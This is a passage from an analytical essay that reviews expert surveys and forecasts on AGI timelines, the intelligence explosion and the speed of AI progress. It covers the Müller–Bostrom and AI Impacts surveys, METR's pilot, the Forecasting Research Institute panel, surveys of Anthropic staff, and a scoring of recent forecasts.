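Every group thought superintelligence unlikely within two years of human-level AI but gave it at least an even chance within 30 years. The survey did not ask about 5 or 10 years, which many people would still call fast. The AGI conferences supplied 42% of the replies and attracted people who already wanted to build general AI, which considerably raised the overall 30-year figure of 75%.

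Hubert Dreyfus, who had spoken at the philosophy conference, refused to take part, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". To find out whether other sceptics had stayed away, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents to answer, and three did. Those three did not clearly expect human-level AI later than the other respondents, but three answers are too few to show whether sceptics were underrepresented.

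Respondents also chose the approaches that might contribute most to human-level AI. About 40% picked neural networks, more picked cognitive science, and a third picked methods then unknown. These experts gave probabilities for superintelligence but did not agree on how to reach human-level AI first.

### The intelligence explosion in the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, the group that counted technological jumps, has asked similar questions of researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) received replies from 2,778 researchers, 15% of those it reached. Just under 300 of them answered each of three questions about what would follow human-level AI.

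One group read a version of Good's argument, that if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of the 299 who answered, 29% thought the argument likely to be broadly correct, 47% thought it unlikely, and 24% put the chance at about even.

Another group estimated the chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median estimates were 20% within two years of that point and 80% within thirty. The last group estimated the chance of machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" over the same periods, and their medians were 10% and 60%.

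The 10% figure matches Müller and Bostrom's, though this survey was done a decade later and asked about progress from a much more capable AI. But its question counted machines as vastly better if they were "vastly cheaper", so some respondents may have been predicting low prices instead of superintelligence.

The survey's 15% response rate could bias its results if the researchers who did not respond held different views from those who did. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a forum post about the results, argued that researchers with little concern about AI risk may never have opened the survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, although those with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average. Comparing response rates by seniority or field cannot show whether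 people ignored the invitation because they did not take the subject seriously.

### Forecasts of faster progress

The most direct questions about the speed premise come from *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), a small pilot that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were 8 AI experts and 10 superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments or on a public forecasting site. They estimated the chance that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration.

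The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When participants imagined that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' rose only to 20.5%. The experts gave a threefold acceleration better-than-even odds only if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, and even then, some superforecasters doubted it would happen.

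Both groups therefore thought AI could do impressive research without making progress three times as fast, let alone the ten times that Aschenbrenner expects. But a group of 18 is small, METR suspects that its members didn't all read the question the same way, and they answered before METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

### Dates for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a much larger panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's forecasts from April and May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree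 before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

That assumption makes the dates look earlier than they are. The experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, assuming AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by 0.8 gives roughly 20%, 40% and 60%, which moves the 50% date to the late 2050s. The adjusted 20% by 2039 is still far above Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4% by 2043, though their definition also required cheap physical work.

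The wording of a question can shift such dates by decades. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined answers gave an even chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116, 69 years later, for occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Perhaps respondents pictured whole professions disappearing when they read "full automation of labor", although the question was only about what would be feasible.

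Survey results also depend on analysts' choices. Each researcher supplies only three points, such as the years by which the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts have to fit a curve to each person's points and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement.

The Forecasting Research Institute initially misreported the answers to a question about AI progress by 2030. It asked panellists what share of the panel would eventually say that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, but reported their answers as the probability of each scenario. Someone certain that progress would be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, and would therefore answer 25% for a scenario they thought had no chance of happening. The blogger titotal published an analysis of the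 error, and the institute corrected its report, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

None of these dates depends on AGI coming from pre-trained models. Tech Brew (2025) reports a survey in which 51% of AI researchers agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, however, about three-quarters of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. A researcher who expects AGI to come from new methods can hold both views.

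### People inside the companies

Company leaders give much earlier dates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in early 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027 (quoted in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*). In the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of such predictions.

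Employees share much of their leaders' confidence. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) put mostly the same questions to Anthropic's staff and to American adults. Of the staff who replied, 91% expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current job by then.

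A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, and adds that the two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now. When the researchers put people's answers into an economic model, the median implied growth for 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff. At 17.1% a year, the American economy would double in about four and a half years, close to the four-year doubling that Christiano calls a slow takeoff. But the growth figures depend on the model as well as on what people believe.

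A Nobel-level discovery does not require AGI, so someone could agree with the 91% and still reject every premise of the staged argument. AlphaFold can do little except predict the structure of molecules, but two of its developers shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2024.

Anthropic's staff also have reasons for optimism that are unrelated to evidence. Many own shares in the company, and people who doubt that AI will matter much are less likely to work there. But the staff also use models that outsiders have not seen. Their work is unusually well suited to AI as well. Among people who use AI for work, 59% of the staff and 26% of the public report a task that now takes a quarter of the time it used to, or less.

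*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, is harder to explain by financial interest. The signers see "a real risk" that automated research will accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They want governments to develop ways to slow that progress, which could cost their employers money. But the statement gives no probability, and because people chose whether to sign, it does not show how many of their colleagues agree.

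### How forecasts since 2025 turned out

Todd compared the central estimates in forecasts from roughly the past 18 months with the latest results as of October 2026. He used his own published and formal forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, surveys of researchers, and *AI 2027*. For his own formal forecasts, he also checked whether the result fell inside the range he had given.

| Quantity and date | Forecast | Result |
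|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task completed 80% of the time, end of 2026 | About 3 hours (most forecasters) | About 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
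| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that what the leaders expected in six months usually took six to eighteen months. Elon Musk was less accurate than that. According to Gizmodo, he predicted in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025.

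Forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers answered the newest edition of the AI Impacts survey, and their median forecast for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' study gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

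Other forecasting records show the same pattern. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%, according to posts by the Forecasting Research Institute. For AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), 421 people made predictions between November 2024 and January 2025, a period in which OpenAI announced its o3 model. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that o3's score on FrontierMath had already passed the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who responded before the announcement.

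Todd's method is simple and easy to check, but unlike a formal scoring rule, it does not measure how much probability each person gave to what happened. For three of his five formal forecasts, the result fell within his range, and for the other two, progress was faster than he predicted. If he meant each range to contain the result 80% of the time, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still get three or fewer right about a quarter of the time. That calculation assumes the five forecasts are independent, but the same advances in reasoning raised the scores in both mathematics and programming.

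Scoring forecasts before their deadline also tends to reveal the ones that were too low first. If a model reaches 94% in September, a forecast of 32% by the end of December has already failed, but a forecast of 99% can't be judged too high until the year ends. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. This bias cannot explain errors as large as those in mathematics.

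Anyone who always expects rapid progress will also look like a good forecaster when progress is rapid. Company leaders forecast well over these 18 months, but people with the same habit would have forecast badly in the 1970s, when funding for AI collapsed. The 18 months are therefore closer to a single test of the leaders' judgement than to dozens of separate tests.

### What the record implies for the later steps

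Forecasters who underestimated how fast AI test scores and revenue would rise have not necessarily underestimated the chance of superintelligence. Most of them expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right.

The errors give some reason to expect AGI earlier than the panel's median of 2050, and the panel has begun to shift its forecasts in that direction. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040. Experts now give an 11% chance that this impact will be comparable to the rise of humans.

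An earlier date for AGI would neither support nor weaken the speed premise. Müller and Bostrom's 10% is the chance of superintelligence within two years after human-level AI, so it could be equally accurate whether human-level AI arrived in 2030 or 2060. Nobody can check that forecast until human-level AI exists.

Todd explains his errors partly by saying that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the speed-up of 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. If other forecasters did the same, they may also give too little weight to future acceleration. But that speed-up came mostly from human researchers, so it does not show that forecasters underestimate how much automated researchers could achieve.

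The question in METR's pilot will provide a better test because it has a deadline. By the start of 2029, it should be possible to tell whether the threefold acceleration in effective compute has happened. Experts will still have to judge how much computing the older methods would have needed to match the newer models, and they may disagree.
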